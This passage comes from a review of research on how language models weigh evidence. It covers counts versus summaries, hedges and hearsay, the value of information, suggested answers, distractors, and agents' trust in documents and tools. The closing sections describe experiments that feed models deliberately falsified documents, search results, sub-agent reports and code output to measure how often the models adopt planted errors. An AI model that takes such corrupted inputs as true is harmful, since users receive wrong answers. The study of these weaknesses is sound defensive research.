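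### One estimate, two weights

Suppose the old evidence consists of n tosses and the receiver then sees m more. Pooling the counts gives

new estimate = (n × old proportion + m × new proportion) / (n + m).

Here n is the *evidence weight*, the number of new observations that the old estimate is worth. If the next 16 tosses include only 4 heads, the same starting estimate leads to very different results:

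| Old evidence | Estimate before | Estimate after 4 heads in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | 75% | 35% |
| 300 heads in 400 tosses | 75% | 73% |

(Laplace's rule would start the first estimate at 67%, but the final figures would be almost the same.)

A receiver that knows only the 75% has to guess how many tosses it summarizes, but the new results can help. Suppose the receiver considers 4 and 400 equally likely. Getting 4 heads in 16 new tosses is over 400 times as probable if the summary described 4 tosses, because 400 tosses would have shown that the rate was close to 75%. The receiver should therefore conclude that the summary rested on little evidence and lower its estimate to about 36%.

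### Records and summaries

*Same Answer, Different Future* tested this with nine open-weight models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, and three proprietary ones. A model read either 64 coin tosses in order or a summary of how many were heads and tails. It then read 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads. The researchers measured how strongly the final estimate followed the old and new proportions, and computed

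evidence weight = 16 × (effect of old proportion) / (effect of new proportion).

For an ideal receiver that starts with Laplace's rule, the two effects are 64/82 and 16/82, so the weight is 64 for both the record and the summary. The researchers asked for the estimate in two ways, as the probability of heads on the next toss and as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. Both ways of asking should also give the same weight.

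| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 39 | 67 | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58 | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came close to 64 throughout, while GPT-6 Sol gave the record about the right weight and the summary too little. The comparison slightly favors Claude Opus 5.5 because the researchers couldn't turn off its reasoning. Among the open models, the largest were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The errors went in both directions, so no fixed correction to a summary's weight would work for every model.

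A model's current answer doesn't reveal these differences, which appeared even when a record and a summary had produced estimates within 2 percentage points of each other. In these pairs, seeing 75% heads instead of 25% in the new tosses should change the final estimate by about 10 points. It changed Gemma-3-27B's estimate by 15 points after a record and 24 after a summary, and Qwen3.8-27B's by 11 points after a record and 4 after a summary.

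The three smallest models barely used the count in the summary. When the count rose from 8 to 64, the summary's weight should have grown eightfold, but it grew by a factor of 3.5 at most and sometimes fell. The researchers suggest that models keep no running count of their evidence and recover its weight by rereading the text. When they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's computation, the record kept only 29% of its weight, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48.

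Reasoning brought the weights of both forms to between 58 and 67 in the three Qwen models that the researchers tested this way. These models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed a proportion from the total. Counting was the weak point. After a 64-toss record, 64% to 79% of answers matched the true pooled counts, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. The record also took more than twice as many tokens. For a model that reasons, a correct summary with counts can therefore be better than the record itself. (A later section deals with incorrect summaries from other agents.)

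### A claim with no count behind it

*Same Answer, Different Future* also includes summaries without counts in its prompts, such as "Most of the observed outcomes were H", but it reports weights for summaries only when they include counts. The closest comparison is a claim whose source is described as 95% or 55% accurate, which gives a rate but no sample size.

To calculate the ideal response, suppose the source either has the rate exactly right or provides no information about it. If it says that the chance of heads is 75%, the receiver's estimate should be:

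| New tosses | Source 95% accurate | Source 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 64% |
| 12 heads in 16 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 heads in 16 | 28% | 28% |

A claim that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should at first get less weight if it comes from the weaker source. But 4 heads in 16 tosses is so unlikely at that rate that the claim should be rejected whichever source made it. If the earlier evidence is instead a record of 48 heads in 64 tosses, adding those 16 tosses should lower the estimate only from 75% to 65%.

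Of the six open models the researchers ran themselves, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source and moved away from its claim after new tosses. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Gemma-3-12B discounted the weaker source but didn't move away from its claim. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B both accepted the two sources' claims in full at first. After 16 tosses, Qwen3-8B kept 77% of the stronger source's influence and only 30% of the weaker one's, while Gemma-3-27B kept 88% and 74%. Qwen3.8-27B discounted the weaker source slightly and kept about 30% of either claim's influence.

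A source's influence here means how much the estimate changes when its claim is higher or lower. Even with Qwen3-32B, the weaker source had 82% of the influence of a fully trusted one, when it should have had 55%. After the new tosses, the stronger source kept 83% of its influence and the weaker one kept 45%. With an ideal receiver, each would keep less than 10%. These patterns also depend on the question. Qwen3-8B did discount the weaker source from the start when asked about the next toss instead of the next 100.

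The three proprietary models gave a claim a weight of only 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, close to the ideal average of about one toss across the tested claims and sources. These weights combine both kinds of source, so they don't show whether the models distinguished between them.

The models reasoned less reliably here than with counts because they had to choose how to treat the source. In 46% of its reasoning traces, Qwen3-32B recalculated the probability that the source was right. In 47% of its traces, Qwen3.5-122B instead averaged the claim with the new tosses, weighting the claim by the source's stated accuracy. If a source with a stated accuracy of 95% claims that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and 4 of 16 new tosses are heads, this method gives an estimate of about 73%, but the correct answer is 28%.

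### "Someone said that"

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how much models discount a fact when the prompt attributes it to an unnamed person. Each item gave a scene and a statement that might be true of it. The prompt then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The study used separate requests to collect the model's probability for the statement before and after this addition.

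In all 15 model configurations, the stated version moved probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, the reported version moved them 2 to 9 points less. The average movement fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 22.0 to 18.9 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A receiver would show the same average reductions if it accepted such reports 79% of the time (GPT-6.1 Sol) or 86% of the time (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and otherwise ignored them. Nobody knows how often "someone" is right, so we can't tell whether these reductions are too large or too small.

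The reported wording also made more updates go in the wrong direction, though doubting a report should only weaken its effect. The share of such updates rose from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Both models discounted reports against a statement more than reports in its favor. For GPT-6.1 Sol, favorable sentences raised the probability by 25.9 points when stated and 23.3 when reported, while unfavorable ones lowered it by 24.7 points when stated and 16.5 when reported. Jhang noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and a small model, OLMo-2, showed the opposite pattern.

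The size of an update also depends on how the researcher asks for the probability. Jhang compared asking for one number with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The second format made extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) less common in every configuration. In Qwen3-8B, the share of extreme answers fell from 30% to 4%, but the average update also shrank, from 18.6 to 10.7 points. The average update shrank by only 2.5 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and showed no clear decrease in Claude Sonnet 5.5. A small model can therefore appear to update cautiously mainly because of the answer format.

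### Does confidence reflect the kind of evidence?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a confidence. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Original supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
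| Original text plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| Text pointing to a wrong answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text about another question | 86.1% | 70% |

Irrelevant text lowered confidence more than misleading text did, though it should have had no effect. Adding contradictions to good evidence had little effect. When given guesswork, the model often adopted the guessed answer, which raised its accuracy by 15 points, but its confidence fell slightly. Accuracy and confidence happened to end up close together because the model had been so overconfident without any evidence.

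Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker versions of evidence for the right answer, such as a reputable source and an anonymous post. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger version, although accuracy didn't always improve. So these older models responded to the kind of evidence to some extent. We can't tell from the averages whether they adjusted by the right amount, partly because a model's stated confidence is always in the answer it ends up giving, and the evidence may have changed that answer.

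### "Probably", "possibly" and "I'm certain"

Early work found that hedges affected models strongly, but not in sensible ways. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto inserted expressions of certainty and doubt into trivia questions. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), accuracy varied by up to 80% across expressions and dropped when they conveyed high certainty. The study showed that a phrase such as "I'm sure" could change how well a model answered, but it did not show how much weight a model gives to a hedged claim.

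Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, came closer to that question. They presented false claims in 19 ways to 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, testing each model only on facts it got right unaided. "The capital of France might be London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" persuaded models less than the average phrasing. Commands such as "Remember that...", appeals to authority and a tone suited to children persuaded them more than average. "Definitely" and "I've heard that" had no clear effect either way. The models therefore responded to some signs of doubt, but also to features such as a tone suited to children, which does not make a claim more likely to be true.

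To use a hedge correctly, a receiver also has to know what probability it stands for. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into probabilities and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. If a source started from even odds, reading its "possible" as 51% makes it almost no evidence, while reading it as 37% makes it evidence against the claim.

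Human use of hedged words is not a firm standard either. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models read the same expression as a higher probability if they already believed the statement. This effect was much stronger in models than in people. It can make a model count its own opinion twice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of A, and an independent source says A is "likely", meaning 70%. The model should move to 90%. If its own belief leads it to read "likely" as 85%, it will move to 96%.

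Replacing a number with a word also loses information, even when the same model translates in both directions. Petridis and colleagues asked each model to put a probability into words and then, in a separate request, to turn those words back into a number. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 25 for always answering 50%. A 15-point error can turn 70% into 85%, which roughly doubles the weight of the evidence in log-odds.

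A hedge from a model can correspond to a different probability than the same hedge from a person. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions and used them to interpret the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on a set of math problems. They then fitted a probability to each expression from how often a model's answers were right when it used that expression, which made the hedges more informative. This applies Dawid's correction for a miscalibrated forecaster to words, and it requires a record of how the source has used them.

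## Can information that may be ignored make decisions worse?

An ideal decision-maker ordinarily doesn't expect free information to make its decisions worse, because it can always ignore the information. Language models often do make worse decisions with more information, because they don't reliably ignore what they should. A wrong answer in the prompt can make a model fail problems it would otherwise solve, and irrelevant facts can disrupt its reasoning. In unusual situations, even an ideal decision-maker should decline to look at free information. In the one experiment that created such situations, most models looked anyway.

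### Why free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker

Suppose a decision-maker has to choose an action a and can first see a signal, which takes the value k with probability P(k). Let E(a|k) be the expected payoff of action a when the signal is k. Without the signal, the decision-maker has to pick one action for every case, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(k) × E(a|k) ].

With the signal, it can pick the best action for each value of k, and expects

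Σ P(k) × [ max over a of E(a|k) ].

The second amount can't be smaller than the first. The action that achieves the first amount is still available for every k, so the best action for each k is at least as good. The second amount is larger if some signal would reveal a strictly better action. Good published this proof in 1967, but Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

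Even a bad source can't make decisions worse. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the proof in *Don't Look Now* with a free tip on a horse race. Suppose a bet wins or loses $1 and the horse has an even chance, so the average gain from betting is zero. The tipster predicts a win half the time, but the horse wins only 40% of those races and 60% of the others. Someone who knows this can gain an average of 10 cents per race by betting only when the tipster predicts a loss.

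*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives a more general result that compares two sources. It treats one source as more informative than another if a decision-maker can use the first to achieve any level of risk achievable with the second. This holds when someone could reproduce the second source's signals from the first's by discarding detail or adding noise. For example, anyone could replace the separate 90% and 50% scores from the source in the first section with a flat 70%. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extends the result to signals with infinitely many possible values. Discarding all detail leaves no information, so the theorem about free information follows from this result.

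### What the theorem takes for granted

Information is "free" if it takes no money or time and doesn't require giving up other opportunities. A later section covers information that isn't free. The proof also depends on several less obvious assumptions.

Information that may be ignored can be expected to do no harm only if the decision-maker will use it correctly and knows this in advance. Skyrms describes two people who would do better not to look: a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. A language model that gives weak advice too much weight has a milder form of the same problem.

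Information can also make a decision worse if getting it changes the options. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms describes, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to check that it is. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The novel is the better choice, but reading a plot summary first would spoil it.

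A third assumption is that looking tells the decision-maker exactly which signal it received. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer who can only narrow the hand's position down to three neighboring directions. If the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" looks 67% likely to win, but it will lose. Likewise, if the hand is at an even number, a bet on "odd" looks 67% likely to win but will lose. Someone who will act on such glances should therefore refuse to look before betting. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what the observer learns, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious.

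The theorem can also fail when somebody has predicted what the decision-maker will do. In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she expected you not to. At first, you consider the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you'll take the white box, which is worth $1 on average by that estimate. If you do look, you'll conclude that she probably foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by the same estimate.

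Some theories of choice conflict with the theorem for another reason. *Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. The theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms explains that it also recommends refusing a free look inside the opaque box, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

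The theorem concerns one decision-maker, but other people may respond to the same information. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community in which everyone will have 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and people can trade claims to corn in either. Someone who alone knows that a good year is coming can trade away their claims to bad-year corn, which will be worthless, and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns this at the same time, prices adjust immediately and everyone still ends up with 200 units. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the news, but it would be valuable if people could use it to decide what to plant.

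Public news can do harm even when everyone is free to ignore it. Suppose one farmer harvests 200 units if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and a neighbor's harvest is the reverse. If the chance of rain is 50%, both are more secure if they agree in advance to share equally, which guarantees each of them 100 units. But if a perfect forecast came out before they agreed, the lucky farmer would have no reason to share. The unlucky farmer couldn't prevent this by ignoring the forecast, because the lucky one could still use it.

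### How a suggested answer changes a model's probabilities

For a language model, the doubtful assumption is usually that it will use the information correctly. Kawada and Kellis tested this with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters, in more than ten million trials. The problems covered eight domains, including arithmetic, logic, genetics and quantum mechanics, and a program could check every answer. The models solved each problem with a suggested answer in the prompt, either as a tool result or as a user's remark, in addition to the separate solo and judging trials described earlier. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to an answer before they suggested it.

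An earlier section introduced their rule for two competing answers, in which the model multiplies its prior log-odds by a weight w and adds a push from the evidence. The general version covers all the answers at once. If q(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y unaided, then

final probability of y is proportional to q(y)^w × e^push for the suggested answer, and to q(y)^w for every other answer.

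In the earlier example of 4 × 28 + 15, suppose the model puts 70% on the right answer, 127, 25% on 137 and 5% on 138, and that w is 0.5 and the push is 1.5. If a calculator reports 137, the model will put 68% on 137 and 25% on the right answer. If the calculator reports 138, the model will put 43% on 138 and 36% on the right answer. The push is the same in both cases, but it adds more probability to 137, which the model already considered more likely than 138.

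In the nine models that took the full arithmetic test, the weight on the model's own prior depended on how the suggestion arrived, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's remark and from 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool result. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, put no weight on its prior after a tool result.

The pushes were much larger than in the example, between 7 and 36 depending on the model. A push of 7 can be reasonable. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers. It would seldom name any particular number by mistake, so the correct push under Bayes' rule is 7.8. But a push of 36 would make sense only for a source that is practically infallible.

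The rule also implies that the order of messages matters, which it shouldn't for independent evidence. If w is 0.5 and one message pushes the model by 2 towards one answer, then a second pushes it by 2 towards a rival, the second message also halves the effect of the first. The model ends up leaning by 1 towards the rival. Kawada and Kellis found this kind of order effect when they gave the arithmetic models two messages in both orders.

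### How reliable does a source have to be?

We can work out when a source helps a receiver that behaves this way. Let G be the receiver's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the receiver's accuracy with the source is

r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻.

Setting this equal to G and solving for r gives the reliability at which the source makes no difference:

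threshold = (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

As long as correct suggestions leave the receiver more accurate than wrong ones, a source above the threshold helps and a source below it does harm. Here are two invented receivers:

| Receiver | Alone | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Threshold | With a 40% source | With a 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 5% | 7% | 35% | 72.5% |
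| Strong | 80% | 95% | 40% | 73% | 62% | 89.5% |

The source that is right 40% of the time more than triples the weak receiver's accuracy but lowers the strong receiver's by 18 percentage points. An ideal receiver could have kept the strong receiver's original 80% accuracy by ignoring the source, so the whole loss comes from giving bad suggestions too much weight.

The formula assumes that the receiver reacts to suggestions the same way however reliable the source is. If a receiver trusts weak sources less, its accuracy after either kind of suggestion will be closer to its accuracy without one, and it will lose less accuracy.

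Kawada and Kellis found the same reversal in real models, using correct suggestions and near misses (wrong numbers close to the answer). On problems that a model almost never solved alone, near misses raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because they still narrow the search. On problems that a model usually solved alone, they cut accuracy from 76% to 22% in one group and from 100% to 41% in another.

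The next table shows where the effects changed sign, measured by the model's unaided accuracy on a problem. A dash means there was no single crossing point.

| Model | Near misses do harm above | Correct suggestions stop helping above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | – |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.5% | 55% |
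| Qwen3-14B | 47% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | – |

The last column is surprising because a correct suggestion should never lower accuracy. In five of the nine models, the threshold exceeded 100% for a range of problems, so no source whose errors were near misses could have helped there, however reliable it was. On problems that models solved 10% of the time, the threshold was below zero in eight of the nine, so even a source that always gave near misses would have improved their answers.

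No single rule for using a source is therefore best on every problem, but always consulting a fairly good source reduced accuracy only modestly. When the source was right 80% of the time and problems were spread evenly over unaided accuracies from 10% to 90%, always consulting it reduced accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting it only where it helped, while never consulting it reduced accuracy by 18 to 35 points. These results come from open models of moderate size, so the crossing points are a poor guide to what the strongest current models would do.

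### Errors that the receiver already favors

Two sources with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm, because some errors are more persuasive than others. For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis found the model's most common wrong answer. They compared how often the model accepted that answer with how often it accepted other wrong answers about as far from the correct one.

Gemma-4-31B accepted its own favorite error 65% of the time but accepted only 6% of the other wrong answers. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their favorite errors 99% of the time and other wrong answers 63% to 66% of the time. The difference was only 6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, which accepted almost any answer.

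The rule for suggested answers explains the pattern, since a suggestion sways a model more easily if the model already rates that answer as plausible. Before anyone suggested it, the favorite error was more probable than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of the problems in this comparison, depending on the model.

If a source is wrong 20% of the time and, when wrong, always gives Gemma-4-31B's most common error, the model will adopt a wrong answer from it in 13% of trials. The figure is about 1% for a source that is wrong equally often but makes unrelated errors. This gap overstates the accuracy lost, because the model would have made some of the errors it adopts from the first source anyway, but that source also fails to correct them.

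As an earlier section explained, Bayes' rule prescribes a smaller push when a source's errors are this predictable. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so a second model is likely to supply just the errors that the first finds most convincing. Kawada and Kellis add that tests of faulty tools often insert an arbitrary wrong value, which will tend to understate the danger. (They also traced how suggested answers take effect inside the network, which a later section covers.)

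### Irrelevant facts

An irrelevant fact carries no information about the answer, so if a model becomes less accurate after reading one, the cause is how the model handles it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, tested the effect of irrelevant facts on arithmetic word problems. They generated the problems from diagrams of linked quantities, such as the numbers of different supermarkets on several campuses. Some quantities were needed to find the answer and the rest were distractors. This let them vary the number of necessary steps from 2 to 5 and, independently, the number of distractors from 1 to 15.

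A solution counted as correct only if every intermediate calculation was right. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 reduced Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less.

Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing as a power of the number of distractors, and report a larger exponent for longer problems. This can only be a loose description, because with the exponent for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems, 0.49, the error rate would nearly quadruple between 1 distractor and 15, but it actually rose only from 57% to 81%.

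A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 36% on problems with distractors after training on problems without them, but 78% after training on heavily distracting ones. It scored 82% on problems without distractors after either kind of training. On problems longer than those in training, the gain from training with distractors was smaller, from 13% to 19%.

These models are now old, and several newer ones are hard to distract just by adding more irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. Most of the open-weight models tested were stable up to 32 irrelevant rules, and several still answered every problem correctly with 128. But DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules.

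Distractors that resemble the relevant material do more harm. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used math problems in Bengali, the most disruptive distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. A small Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy fell from 54% to 13% on one set of problems. Reasoning models did better, but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models.

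*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that distractors more similar to the question made models reason for longer and answer less accurately. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to have gone to material that looked useful. A confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistake, so reasoning less might not have helped.

The problem also occurs with images. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), reasoning models that interpret images generally mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers. Reasoning can lead a model either to dismiss a distractor or to build an argument on it.

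### Records better left unread

In the studies described so far, the models would have lost nothing by ignoring the useless information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) instead tested whether agents notice that reading something can remove an option.

The test consists of 60 short stories in which an agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change something. In one version of the rules, reading a record only provides information. In the other, anything the agent has read stays true, so it can no longer change that part of the past.

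In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head brought to the right gate, but there is a 70% chance that the head was left behind in a hall. The agent can go back and carry the head onto the troupe's van. A notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall. Under the first version, the photo is useless because the agent should carry the head onto the van whatever the photo shows. Under the second version, the agent can't move the head if it has read the photo and seen the head in the hall. There is a 70% chance that the photo shows this, so reading it lowers the agent's chance of success from 100% to 30%. The best plan under this version is to read the notice, leave the photo unread and carry the head onto the van, which always succeeds.

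Half of the stories contain a trap record like this photo. In another fifteen, the agent must read a record to act well. In the last fifteen, the key record locks something but is still worth reading. Refusing to read anything is therefore a poor strategy. In the trap stories, under the second version of the rules, an agent that reads nothing would succeed 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the best strategy and 41% for an agent that reads the trap first and then plays perfectly.

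Each model played every story 12 times under each version. The table gives the results for the trap stories. In the versions shown in the last two columns, notes under each record stated exactly what reading that record would lock.

| Model | Reads trap when harmless | Reads trap when it locks | Success when it locks | Reads trap with notes | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
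| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% | 4% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% | 12% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% | 81% | 39% |
| Best strategy | – | 0% | 91% | 0% | 91% |

DeepSeek Flash came close to the best strategy without help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap more often when doing so was harmful than when it was harmless. Sonnet did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but its higher effort setting doesn't explain why, because Haiku read the trap about as often at that setting as at its own. Sonnet wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku, and most models were more likely to read the trap when their replies were shorter, but Zhang didn't control reply length, so these results don't show that writing less was the cause.

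Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but failed to apply it before they read. After a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of those cases, but nearly always said it would fail. In a story about framing some scrolls, Haiku calculated that acting immediately would succeed about 60% of the time, and noted that reading a photo might make the change impossible. It read the photo anyway, which halved its chance of success.

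Reminders helped these three models a lot, especially when they appeared under every record. A single sentence after the rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, prevented a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Putting the same reminder under every record, including the safe ones, cut trap reads to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, and the models still read the records they needed. This worked as well as the notes naming what each record locked, so the models could evidently figure that out themselves once prompted. Neither reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

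The exact rates depend on the wording, since a paraphrase of the rule raised Sonnet's trap reads by another 21 percentage points. Time travel also makes the harm from looking unusually explicit. Zhang's everyday examples of such harm are a read receipt, which tells the sender that someone has seen a message, and a laboratory test that uses up its only sample. Zhang didn't test the reminder placed under every record in stories where the key record locks something but is worth reading, so the reminder might discourage models from reading information they need.

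## Do agents discount unreliable tools and documents?

Agents discount unreliable tools and documents, but usually not enough. They reject many obvious errors, and they keep their own answer somewhat more often when they are confident in it. But they often accept plausible errors on questions they would answer correctly by themselves, and rating a search result as unreliable has little effect. Some of this trust is reasonable, because tools are often much more accurate than the agents that use them.

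### Wrong documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) compiled 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. It then changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with versions that ranged from believable to absurd. Bob Green, for example, could become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

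When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31% of the time. Both followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong.

Models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth. They also followed it less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability, but the rate fell by only 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of extra confidence, depending on the subject. A model with well-calibrated confidence would respond much more sharply, switching from the document to its own answer once its confidence exceeded the document's reliability.

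The models' probabilities contained information that the models didn't use when answering. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the document. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers of the same type, then kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where either the model or the document was right, this raised accuracy from 62% to 75%, but the model rejected correct documents more often.

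Most of the documents in this experiment were wrong, which is unusual. The prompt didn't warn the models about this and told them to use the retrieved text. By the threshold formula in the previous section, documents that were right more than about 40% of the time would still have raised GPT-4o's accuracy.

Newer models behave similarly. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that, on all but one question set, models took the document's answer in most cases where it conflicted with their own. In its tests, GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often.

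### Three corrupted tools

An agent has more control than a model that reads a supplied document, because it chooses what to look up and can look again. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether this protects it. They gave 14 models, mostly open or low-cost ones, three tools and altered what the tools returned:

- With web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz when the question asked for Germany's current chancellor.
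- With a sub-agent, a second model that reads documents for the first, the agents summarized papers and novels. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's reports. One false report described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- With a code executor, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems in Python. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

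The table gives averages over the 14 models. The override rate covers items that a model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the arithmetic problems by itself, but wrong output from the code executor overrode 60% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the most resistant, with override rates of 21% for search and 7% for code.

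The agents did distrust some errors. They adopted 12.6% of wrong search results that answered a different question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, compared with 36.9% of those that gave invented names or absurd numbers. In the arithmetic problems, they adopted 56% of errors that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. They also adopted 13% of errors in addition, compared with 57% in logarithms, which are harder to check mentally.

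For arithmetic, six of the models adopted 40% of the wrong numbers that came from the code executor, but only 2% when the prompt presented the same numbers as a statement from the user. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told agents with the executor to use it to solve the problem. For search, the two rates were almost the same, at 75% and 77%.

More capable models had the same weakness. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. These rates are rough because each model answered each question only once with the altered results. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 14% to 55%.

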